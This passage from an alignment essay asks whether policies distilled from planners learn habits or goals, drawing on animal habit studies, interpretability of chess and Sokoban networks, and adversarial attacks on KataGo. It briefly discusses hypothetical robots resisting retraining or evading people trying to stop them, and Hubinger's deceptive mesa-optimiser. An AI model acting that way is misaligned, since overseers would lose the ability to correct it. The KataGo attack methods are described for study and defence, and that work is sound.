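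The model reproduces the insensitivity to devaluation and a related effect, in which animals keep acting even though the food now arrives whether they act or not. It also explains why people and animals in choice experiments tend to repeat their last choice regardless of how it turned out.

This rule is a simple form of behavior cloning. It performs gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}[\mathbf{1}(a) - H]^2$ between the action taken and the stored strength. The slope of this error with respect to $H$ is $-[\mathbf{1}(a) - H]$, so one step with step size $\alpha$ gives the update above. With enough repetition, each $H$ settles near the fraction of times the animal took that action in that situation. A policy network learns from recorded actions in much the same way, but it uses the same weights for many situations, so what it learns in one room carries over to others.

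Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe how control of behavior passes between a goal-directed system and a habit system. The habit system learns from everything the animal does, including actions that the goal-directed system chose. They simulated an agent for which action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials they swapped the probabilities. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favoring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. A distilled policy likewise lags behind its planner because it learns from the actions the planner chooses.

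Unlike LeCun's policy, which trains only on the planner's output, an animal's habit system also learns from the actions it produced itself, so a habit can reinforce itself. If engineers instead trained the policy on everything the robot did, the training data would include the policy's own past mistakes as examples of correct behavior.

Miller and colleagues also cite evidence from the brain for separating habits from reward. Planning and model-free learning recruit largely overlapping circuits, most of which goal-directed behavior needs, while habits depend on different circuits. Miller's group suggests that both kinds of reward learning belong to a single goal-directed system and that habits lie outside it.

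In another model, by Karl Friston and colleagues, a habit again forms by copying planned behavior. A simulated agent looks for a reward in one of the two arms of a T-shaped maze, and a colored cue at the bottom shows which arm holds it. At first the agent plans a visit to the cue before choosing an arm. After the reward has stayed in the same arm for about 18 trials, the agent is confident enough to skip the cue. A habit system that has been learning from these choices can then take over. If the reward later moves, the agent goes to the wrong arm out of habit, without checking the cue. A distilled policy could lose the planner's precautions in the same way if most of its examples come from a time when the planner no longer needed those precautions.

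### Action prediction errors

The term in brackets in the repetition rule is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) found a signal of this kind in mice. Thirsty mice put their noses into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. They then had to choose the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low, and got a drop of water if they chose correctly.

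The team measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when water came and fell when it didn't, which fits a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain and hardly responded to the water.

The signal in the tail did not simply track movement either. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not explain the decrease. It was also smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound. When the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal, as expected if the new sound did not yet predict that movement. Tripling the water or withholding it had no significant effect on the signal.

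Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the dopamine signal drives learning by using light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice came to favor the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. The light did not shift their choices on the trials when it was on, so it probably strengthened the link between sound and action for later trials. Triggering dopamine when the mice reached a side port and learned whether they had won water did not produce this preference.

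In the team's computer model, the repetition system cannot learn the task alone. A simulated mouse with only that system starts by choosing at random and learns to keep choosing at random. A reward-based system can learn the task alone, but the two together learn faster, and the repetition system gradually takes over if the reward-based links fade. Real mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training but changed the animals' choices more and more once they were right over 65% of the time. Similarly, a policy that copied only itself would never discover a detour around a vase, but it can keep one that the planner found.

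Most of these experiments used between 5 and 15 mice. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, so the signal may have more than one function. Because the mice were always thirsty, the study doesn't show whether trained mice would keep responding for water they no longer wanted.

"Value-free" describes only the teaching signal. As Greenstreet and colleagues note, the mice began repeating these actions because doing so brought water, so the links preserve what was once worth doing. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, the team's leader, Marcus Stephenson-Jones, calls the result a "default policy". The fixed objective likewise determines which actions a distilled policy copies, although the policy can't detect when the reasons for them no longer apply.

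### Replay and the trouble with human habits

An animal can learn from its planning without acting. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto had people learn a task in which a first choice led to later states with different rewards. The participants then learned that the later rewards had changed, without seeing the first choice again. When they returned to the first choice, many switched, which a system that learns only from direct experience should not do. Keeping them busy with another task made switching less common, and a short rest helped restore it. Gershman and his co-authors concluded that a fast system controls the choice, and that a planning system trains the fast system by replaying and simulating experience.

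In *Offline Replay Supports Planning in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for such replay in brain scans. While participants took breaks from a similar task, their brains showed activity patterns associated with the earlier stage. People with stronger evidence of replay were more likely to change their choice afterwards, but this correlation doesn't prove that replay caused the change. The fast system that Gershman and his co-authors describe also stores values learned from reward, so it is closer to the model by Daw, Niv and Dayan than to learning by repetition.

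In LeCun's design, replay would mean running the planner on remembered or simulated states while the robot is idle, then retraining the policy on the results. After a change in the objective, the robot could adjust its habits overnight, but only for rooms that it remembers or that its world model can simulate.

Experimenters have had trouble producing habits in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). They used versions of four published tasks, and extra training never made people less sensitive to devaluation. In two of the attempts, they tried to replicate the one published study that had found the effect. A few days of practice may be too little, or people may go back to planning when they notice that something in an experiment has changed.

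Psychologists also disagree about what a habit is. Andreas Eder and David Dignath argue in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) that habits are not inherently insensitive to outcomes, while *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends the claim that habits don't depend on goals.

This dispute weakens the analogy with people more than the case about policies. Nobody can switch off a person's ability to plan, but engineers can run a policy without the planner, as in Mode-1. A change to the objective then has no direct way to affect the policy's action, so the policy must be insensitive to it. A possible exception is that the configurator could signal the change to the policy, but the policy would respond correctly only if its training had covered such signals.

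### Devaluing the vase

Suppose that, in the earlier vase example, the owner no longer cares about the vases and the engineers lower the penalty for breaking one from 50 to zero. In the next room, the planner chooses the direct route because it takes 10 steps and the detour takes 12. The policy still takes the detour and wastes two steps in every room until someone retrains it.

How long retraining takes depends on the method. Under the repetition rule with $\alpha = 0.1$, a detour habit with a strength of 1 falls to $0.9^n$ after $n$ new examples from the planner, so seven examples bring it below one half. If the robot learned from its own actions instead, every detour would reinforce the habit. If the robot stored costs, each attempt at the direct route would move that route's stored cost of 60 a tenth of the remaining distance toward 10. Bringing it below 12 would take 31 attempts, but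 a robot that always picks the route with the lowest stored cost would never make the first one.

In the test, the robot protects vases that no longer matter to the objective, so the policy's action is independent of the current objective. This doesn't support the conclusion that the robot has come to care about vases, because a habit would produce the same action as a learned value. The policy could be taking the detour to keep the vase whole, which would reflect a learned value, or out of habit, because the room looks the way such rooms have always looked.

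The experimenters could also watch whether the rats ate the food. A policy has no separate behavior that would reveal any values, so engineers would have to change the means available to it. They could restore the penalty of 50 and block the usual detour with a cart. The robot could still keep the vase safe by going around the other side or pushing the cart away, though it has never done either in such a room.

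| What chooses the action | Vase penalty set to zero | Penalty of 50, usual detour blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Walks straight ahead | Finds another way to spare the vase |
| Policy with a habit | Takes the detour | Drives into the cart, or does something else without regard to the vase |
| Policy with a learned value | Takes the detour | Finds another way to spare the vase |

A single success wouldn't prove much, because the robot might have a separate habit of pushing carts. But if it spared the vase when faced with many different obstacles, separate habits would be a poor explanation.

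### The harm that habits can do

If policies learn only habits, some of the worst possibilities become unlikely. To resist retraining, or to get around a person trying to stop it, a robot would have to find new means to an end, which it can't do from habit alone. The deceptive network that Hubinger and colleagues describe would also need much more than habits.

A habit can still do serious harm. A robot that always puts the knife down at the left end of the counter will put it there when a child's hand is in the way. Acting much as it did before doesn't make the robot safe, because the same movement now has a different result. But this harm is easier to stop than harm that comes from a goal. If someone moves the child away, the robot won't go looking for the child, whereas a robot with a goal of hurting people might.

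How well this view holds depends on how varied the training was. The rats pressed one lever in one box hundreds of times, so a link between the box and the press was enough to produce the behavior. The key-collecting agent described earlier needed a new route in every level. If an agent can reach keys from any position and around any wall, saying that it has a habit of moving toward keys predicts almost the same behavior as saying that it values them.

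Training from a planner could push a policy in that direction. A planner works out a different route for every layout, so its records contain many routes to the same goal, and a small network may fit them more easily if it represents the goal. LeCun's specialized policies would probably differ from one another. One that repeats the same arm movement all day is likely to learn habits, while one that has to cross thousands of different houses may learn something hard to distinguish from a value.

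## Do such policies contain goals or search?

Watching a policy in familiar situations can't settle whether it has learned a value or only habits. Engineers can learn more by testing it where its usual actions no longer work, or by examining the network's activations as it chooses an action. By examining activations, researchers have found look-ahead in several networks, including a chess policy trained on a planner's results, but they have learned much less about which outcomes these networks favor.

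### Blocking the detour

If a cart blocks the usual detour in the vase example, a robot with a learned value should still find a way to spare the vase, while a robot with only habits should fail to. To tell clearly which kind of robot they have, the engineers would need to test it with many kinds of obstacles and in some control rooms.

Varying the obstacles makes it unlikely that the robot passes by luck. Suppose a robot with only habits spares the vase half the time when something blocks its detour. The chance that it spares the vase with ten unrelated obstacles in a row is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The control rooms contain the same obstacles but no vase, so if the robot takes the same roundabout route there, the vase isn't the reason for it.

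A robot that passes the obstacle test can find new means to an end, but that end may not be protecting vases. If every vase in the test rooms stands on a dark tile, as in training, the robot may be finding new ways to avoid dark tiles. To identify the end, the engineers also need rooms with bare dark tiles and rooms with vases on light tiles. A robot that invents new detours around bare dark tiles has learned a value that differs from the fixed objective.

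The result may also be partial. A robot might get around carts and chairs but fail at a half-closed door. The share of obstacles it overcomes would then be more informative than a pass or fail.

### Look-ahead in a policy trained on search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program of the AlphaZero type. Its policy network can choose a move in a single pass, without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version trained on the search results of an earlier network, which makes it a distilled policy. This version has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays without search.

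The team wanted to know whether Leela's network works out later moves during that single pass or only recognizes promising patterns on the current board. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line. They discarded the puzzles Leela got wrong and those a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. The team counted both sides' moves, so the third move is the player's second.

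Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists through 15 layers. To find out which ones matter, the team used activation patching:

1. They run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right move.
2. They run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They choose alterations that strongly affect Leela's choice but hardly affect the weaker network's.
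3. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. They measure how far the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

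The team also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one of the head's 4,096 attention values to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting all the others to zero had much less effect. The team then trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

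So the network represents a later move and uses it to choose its current one. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. They don't claim that Leela compares several lines, or that it looks ahead in every position.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found some evidence that a chess network compares alternative lines. He took 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines and patched the square of the third move in one line. This often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the two against each other. Probes also detected weak traces of the seventh move. The attention head that Jenner's team had identified mattered more when a line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated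 pattern matching.

That question matters less for judging the habit view than it may seem, because a habit doesn't depend on outcomes, while Leela's choice in these puzzles depends on a representation of what comes later, however the network computes it. The reader who told Millidge that a network might learn to solve problems in order to predict a solver's answers was at least partly right.

### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

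Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked how Leela's choice of move changes from layer to layer. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as though the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met similar criteria.

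The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on them, they found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers favored safe play. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

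To test whether caution was the cause, the team took several measures of safety from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, such as how well protected the king is and how many threats the opponent has. For each measure, they calculated a change in the activations that would make Leela's policy give it less weight. The most effective change, which reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats, raised the share of solved puzzles in the general set from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles.

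The planner would not have made the same mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. When they ran the network's forecast of the game's result on the positions that would follow each move, it also favored the right move in 97.0% of cases. The policy and this forecast share most of their layers, yet the policy chose worse moves than those the forecast favored.

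These positions probably never came up in training. Caution usually helps in ordinary games, and the last layer makes the policy much stronger overall, raising its rating in the team's tournament from 1670 to 2268. The policy seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary positions and also applied it to rare ones, where caution loses the win.

This preference resembles a learned value in some ways. It affects thousands of positions, and it favors a safe king, which the objective rewards only when it helps to win or draw. But the team's measures compare the board only before and after a single move, so they don't show whether the network would pursue safety over several moves by unfamiliar means, as the blocked detour would require. With the change to its activations, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and the change spoiled 129 solutions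 while adding 519. It looks more like a general push toward aggression than the removal of one specific obstacle.

Hubinger and colleagues worried about a network whose internal search serves the wrong goal. In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead found the winning line, but another part of the network made it depart from the planner. Engineers who located Leela's look-ahead and confirmed that it pointed toward checkmate would still have predicted Leela's move incorrectly.

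### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to put as much of a planner as possible into a network. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, evaluate every legal move in every position. This produced about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion move values. Each value is an estimated chance of winning and took up to 50 milliseconds of search. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicts the value of each legal move, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest predicted value.

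This network is closer to a critic than to a policy that copies actions, because it predicts the planner's score. In a comparison of smaller networks with 9 million parameters, the one that predicted move values solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, and the one trained by behavior cloning solved 65.7%. Most of the gap appears to come from the amount of data, since each position provides one best move to copy but about 30 move values to predict.

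The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. A lookup table has no answer for a position it doesn't list, so comparing such a network to a table understates what it learns.

The networks still fall well short of their planners. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included the following programs:

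| Network | Rating without search | Rating of the planner |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero's policy | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela's policy | 2292 | 2858 |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the planner is the full program with 400 simulations per move. In the last row, it is Stockfish with the time limit used for the training data. On the usual Elo scale, the 412-point gap in that row means the network would score about 9% against its teacher.

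The network sometimes fails to finish the game in overwhelmingly winning positions, a weakness that bears directly on whether it has goals. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the team converted all of these reports into a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore had the same training value. In one game, the smallest network could have forced mate in three but played a move that allowed mate in five. That move would still win if the network followed through, but the network has no memory of its earlier moves and may start a different mating line on the next turn.

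The longer the network delays a win, the more likely it is to make a serious mistake. With a hypothetical 1% chance of a serious mistake on each turn, it would get through 50 wasted turns without one only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

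The score of 100% for a slow mate is right only if the player goes on to finish it, and the network may not. A player that valued winning and knew its own limits would lower the score to account for that risk. This suggests that the network has learned how Stockfish rates a move, without treating a win as something it still has to bring about.

However, the evidence for this conclusion is limited. The labels did not score quick mates higher than slow ones, and a planner that scored every forced mate equally could also waste time. LePlanner's controller learned to arrive late for a similar reason.

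The network also can't anticipate draws by repetition. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input leaves out the earlier positions. A policy can therefore fail to reach an outcome because it lacks information, whatever values it has.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

The most detailed studies of planning inside a network use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks follow a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind, in which information passes through the same three layers three times before each action, and a memory carries over from one action to the next. They learned by trial and error from reward, with no planner to imitate, so the results show what a fast network can learn but not what it would learn through distillation.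 A policy without the repeated layers and the memory would also have less capacity for planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes change as the network computes. In one level, the network first represents a short route through a corridor that the player would block by entering, then replaces it with a longer route that works.

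The team also changed the plans directly. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added activations that meant "never" along the short route and activations for an arrow toward the long one. When they changed the last of the three layers, the player took the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Comparable changes to the activations in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The network still solved the level, so these edits changed the means but not the end.

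Bush and colleagues also give examples in which new walls appear partway through a level and block the obvious route for a box, and the network forms a new plan. This is the nearest published match to the blocked detour. The team designed these levels by hand to make the plans visible, so the examples don't show how often the network would succeed. But they make it hard to explain the network's behavior as a fixed habit for each layout.

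In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they showed the network the opening position for six extra steps before letting it act, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Without the extra time, it often pushed the first box too early and made the level unsolvable.

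The network had also learned to gain time for planning. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. The plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. Giving the network six steps of thinking time at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the team retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, the network replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

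Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching. A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas a search generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. They found good evidence of plans but no place where the network compares values, and a probe for a plan's value failed. They have low confidence that the network doesn't search, because it might use a method they didn't look for.

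*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later partly reverse-engineered the same network. It reports that the network stores its plans in separate grids of numbers, most of which stand for a single direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means a box there will go right. Paths start at the boxes and at the targets and grow toward each other square by square. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path grids at each step reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10.5%.

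This mechanism has no separate function that scores finished plans. The targets affect the plans because paths start from them, and what we would call the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be part of how the mechanism builds those paths. LeCun's engineers can read the fixed objective in their code, but they might not find a comparable objective in a policy, even one that plans.

### Finding a goal and changing it

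Look-ahead is evidence of something like internal search, but not yet of an internal objective that differs from the training objective. Leela's look-ahead leads to winning positions and the Sokoban network's plans move boxes onto targets, which are the outcomes their training rewarded.

Two chess networks could both look three moves ahead, one for ways to win the game and the other for ways to capture the queen. Capturing the queen usually helps to win, so the two would agree in most positions. Patching the square of the third move would disrupt both, and a probe could read that move from either. They would differ only in positions where taking the queen allows the opponent to give checkmate, so researchers have to choose such positions deliberately to identify the objective.

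The best candidate so far for a goal that researchers can locate and change comes from a network that navigates mazes containing a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes two edits, one of which subtracts a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese in the maze. This edit makes the network ignore the cheese, but the same vector works in another maze only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode where the cheese is, and subtracting it may be closer to hiding the cheese than to removing a preference for it.

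The other edit targeted the top right corner. The researchers opened a path to the farthest square in that corner, recorded how the network's activations changed, and added that change to its activations in the unaltered maze. This drew the network more strongly to the corner, and the change recorded in one maze often worked in others. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. If so, they found a variable that sets the strength of a goal and increased it. That goal differs from the intended one of reaching the cheese. In the similar mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, agents went to the corner even after the cheese had moved elsewhere. These agents learned from reward, though, not from a planner.

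The closest equivalent in a policy distilled from a planner is the change that made Leela less cautious. That change also worked across many positions, but it altered which moves Leela preferred, and nobody has shown that Leela would pursue safety in new ways.

Combining such an edit with the blocked detour would give a better test. Engineers could look for a direction in the household robot's activations that corresponds to avoiding dark tiles, and subtract it. If the robot has a learned value, it should then cross bare dark tiles in every kind of room, with or without a cart in the way, and still find its way around carts when it has other reasons to. If only its usual detour disappears, the engineers have probably edited a habit.

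## Does the policy steer the planner?

A robot whose policy avoids dark tiles takes pointless detours whenever the policy acts alone. Many planners use a policy to save time, so the policy's faults may also affect the decisions the robot reaches by planning. If they do, engineers can't fully contain the damage by making the robot plan whenever a mistake would be serious.

The policy can steer the planner in three ways. It can produce the first draft of a plan, and it can supply or rank the candidates the planner chooses from. Its behavior can also generate the experience that the world model and the critic learn from.

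### Starting from the policy's draft

In LeCun's design, the policy can draft a plan for the planner to improve. Gradient descent is one of the methods he lists for this. It changes the draft in small steps, so it finds the best plan near the draft, which may not be the best plan overall.

Suppose a table stands in the middle of a room. The planner's objective gives the best route around the table's left side a score of 14 and the best route around its right side a score of 12, where lower is better. Every path between these two routes runs into the table. A policy that tends to go left drafts a left-hand route that scores 17. Gradient descent shortens this route until it scores 14, then stops because moving the path any further right would bring the robot up against the table. The planner never scores the right-hand route, even though that route is better under its objective.

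Destrade and colleagues, who plan with world models of LeCun's type, note that the planning cost can have many local minima, which are plans that no small change improves. Their planner has no policy and starts from 2,000 random variations, so it can reach very different plans. LeCun also lists tree search and dynamic programming, which depend less on a draft than gradient descent does.

A bad draft can do only limited harm, because the planner accepts only changes that lower the predicted cost. It fixes errors that small steps can correct, but where the options lie far apart, it keeps the one the policy chose.

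### Which plans the planner considers

In AlphaZero's training loop, described earlier, the policy's move probabilities guide the search. At each position $s$ in a simulated game, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result the search has found for the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P(s,a)$, called the prior, is the policy's probability for the move. $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that tried the move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favors and the search has not yet explored much, and $c$ sets its weight.

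Take $c = 1.5$ and a search that has run 800 simulations. A move that the search has not tried, with a prior of 0.001 and an initial $Q$ of 0, scores

$$0 + 1.5 \times 0.001 \times \frac{\sqrt{800}}{1} \approx 0.042.$$

A move with a prior of 0.6, 700 visits and a $Q$ of 0.2 scores

$$0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{800}}{701} \approx 0.236.$$

The search therefore continues with the second move. Even if the untried move won by force, the search would miss it, because the move's score depends only on the prior until the search tries it once. If the leading move kept its $Q$ of 0.2 and received nearly all the simulations, the search would first try the other move after about 19,000 simulations.

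The search is much better at correcting the opposite mistake. If the policy gives a blunder a prior of 0.6, the first simulations lower the blunder's $Q$, and the search turns to other moves. But the planner can still miss a good move that the policy gives a low prior, especially when the policy gives a high prior to an adequate one.

Planners for robots often add random candidates for this reason. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a system that learns a world model, a critic and a policy, and plans before every action. The planner samples action sequences in rounds, much like the cross-entropy method described earlier. The policy supplies some of the sequences, as in the system's predecessor, described in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022). The rest come from a broad random distribution, at least in the first round.

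The random candidates help less when the missing plan is harder to find by chance. In the vase example, suppose one random sequence in 100 leads around the vase. The chance that at least one of 300 random sequences does is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If only one in 100,000 does, the chance is about 0.3%. Long plans and bodies with many joints are closer to the second case, where a planner also most needs the policy's help.

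At this stage, WARP-JEPA's trained network proposes every plan the system chooses from, with no random candidates. If every proposal goes straight through the vase, the planner picks the one with the lowest objective value, about 60, even though a detour would score 12. The objective, including its guardrails, has ranked the candidates correctly, but none of them was acceptable.

### Search as a compromise with the policy

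Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what AlphaZero's rule computes. They showed that the shares of simulations going to each move approximate the solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \Big[ \sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(P, y) \Big].$$

Here $y$ is a set of move probabilities. The first term is the value that $y$ is expected to achieve. $\mathrm{KL}(P,y)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $y$ departs from the policy's prior $P$, so the search maximizes value minus a penalty for leaving the policy. The weight of the penalty is

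$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N},$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of legal moves. With $c = 1.5$ and 30 legal moves, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.051 after 800 simulations and about 0.005 after 80,000. A hundred times more search thus makes the pull toward the policy about ten times weaker.

The formula also applies over repeated rounds, in which each new policy learns from the previous search. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 90% and another 10%, although the second move's $Q$ is higher by 0.1. With $\lambda_N = 0.05$, the search raises the second move to about 59%. If the next policy matches these probabilities exactly, the next search raises the move to about 85%, and the one after that to about 95%. The penalty only keeps each search close to the latest policy, so repeated rounds can gradually remove a preference for a lower-value move.

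If the two moves have the same $Q$, the solution is $\bar\pi = P$. The search returns the policy's probabilities unchanged, and training copies them into the next policy. Suppose a garden robot's objective has no term for the flower bed beside the path. If two routes score the same on this objective and the policy tends to take the one through the flowers, more rounds of search and training won't change that tendency.

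The formula assumes every $Q$ is known, but the search provides information only about moves it has tried. Grill and colleagues point out that training improves the target only for moves that the search sampled at least once. The move with a prior of 0.001 received none of the 800 simulations, so its training target is zero, and the next policy will probably give it an even lower prior. To counteract this, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each self-play search. Grill and colleagues instead drew moves at random from $\bar\pi$ during the search, which gives every move some chance of being tried. Their full version of the algorithm, which also uses $\bar\pi$ elsewhere, outperformed the original, most clearly when the search was short.

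Given these results, a learned value could survive in a system that plans. If a robot's policy has learned to avoid dark tiles, it will give low prior probabilities to routes across them. If crossing scores much better than the alternatives and the search tries it, the preference fades over rounds of training. The preference persists if crossing and going around score equally on the objective, or if the search never tries crossing.

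### Experience that the policy selects

In LeCun's design, the agent stores states and costs while the policy acts alone (Mode-1), and the critic trains on that memory. A robot that spends most of its day in Mode-1 trains its critic mostly on places the policy took it. If the policy avoids dark tiles, the memory contains few records of crossing one.

The critic still gives an estimate for a plan that crosses a dark tile, but it must extrapolate from other floors. If the estimate is too favorable, the planner may cross, and the recorded costs will correct the critic. If the estimate is too unfavorable, the planner avoids dark tiles as the policy does, and the robot collects no data that would reveal the error. The planner then avoids them even if the policy no longer drafts plans or proposes candidates.

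The fixed objective offers some protection, because it also scores each predicted state directly and no training data can distort it. The fault affects the critic's estimate of what happens after the plan ends, so it matters more when plans are short. The fault can also affect the world model, which may be poor at predicting how the robot will move on a floor it has never crossed.

### Attacks on Go programs

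*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), discussed earlier, describes two weaknesses in KataGo. More search helped much more against one than the other.

The first attack tricks the policy into ending the game early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker leaves a few stones inside KataGo's territory, so KataGo gets no points for that territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. The policy passes anyway, and the attacker then passes and wins. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and one version still won 88% when KataGo ran eight simulations per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues say the attack transfers only to very low amounts of search. When KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

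The team then trained a second attacker against the version with that rule. This attacker uses the method described earlier, in which KataGo loses a large ring of stones. It still won most games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour for each move on good consumer hardware. A human expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it to beat several top programs without help from a computer.

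KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it was winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. One had attacker and defender take turns training for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. New attackers beat all three defenses, mostly with variants of the ring.

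| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 network | none | 100% |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 18% |
| May 2024 network, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
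| Network after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers in the lower half of the table had trained against the defended networks or close relatives. Although some of the figures come from only 40 or 50 games, they clearly show that more search lowered a given attacker's win rate against a given network without bringing it to zero. The defenses also generalized poorly. In the arms race, each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, then lost to slight variations that human players handle easily.

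### Telling a bad policy from a bad critic

The early pass looks like a policy error that search can correct, because a few simulated moves are enough to show the result of passing. The ring attack probably depends more on the critic. In games it was losing, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the attacker captured the ring, often until one move before. Search uses the critic to evaluate the position at the end of each simulated line, so if the critic rates a doomed ring as safe, longer search helps mainly when those lines reach the capture.

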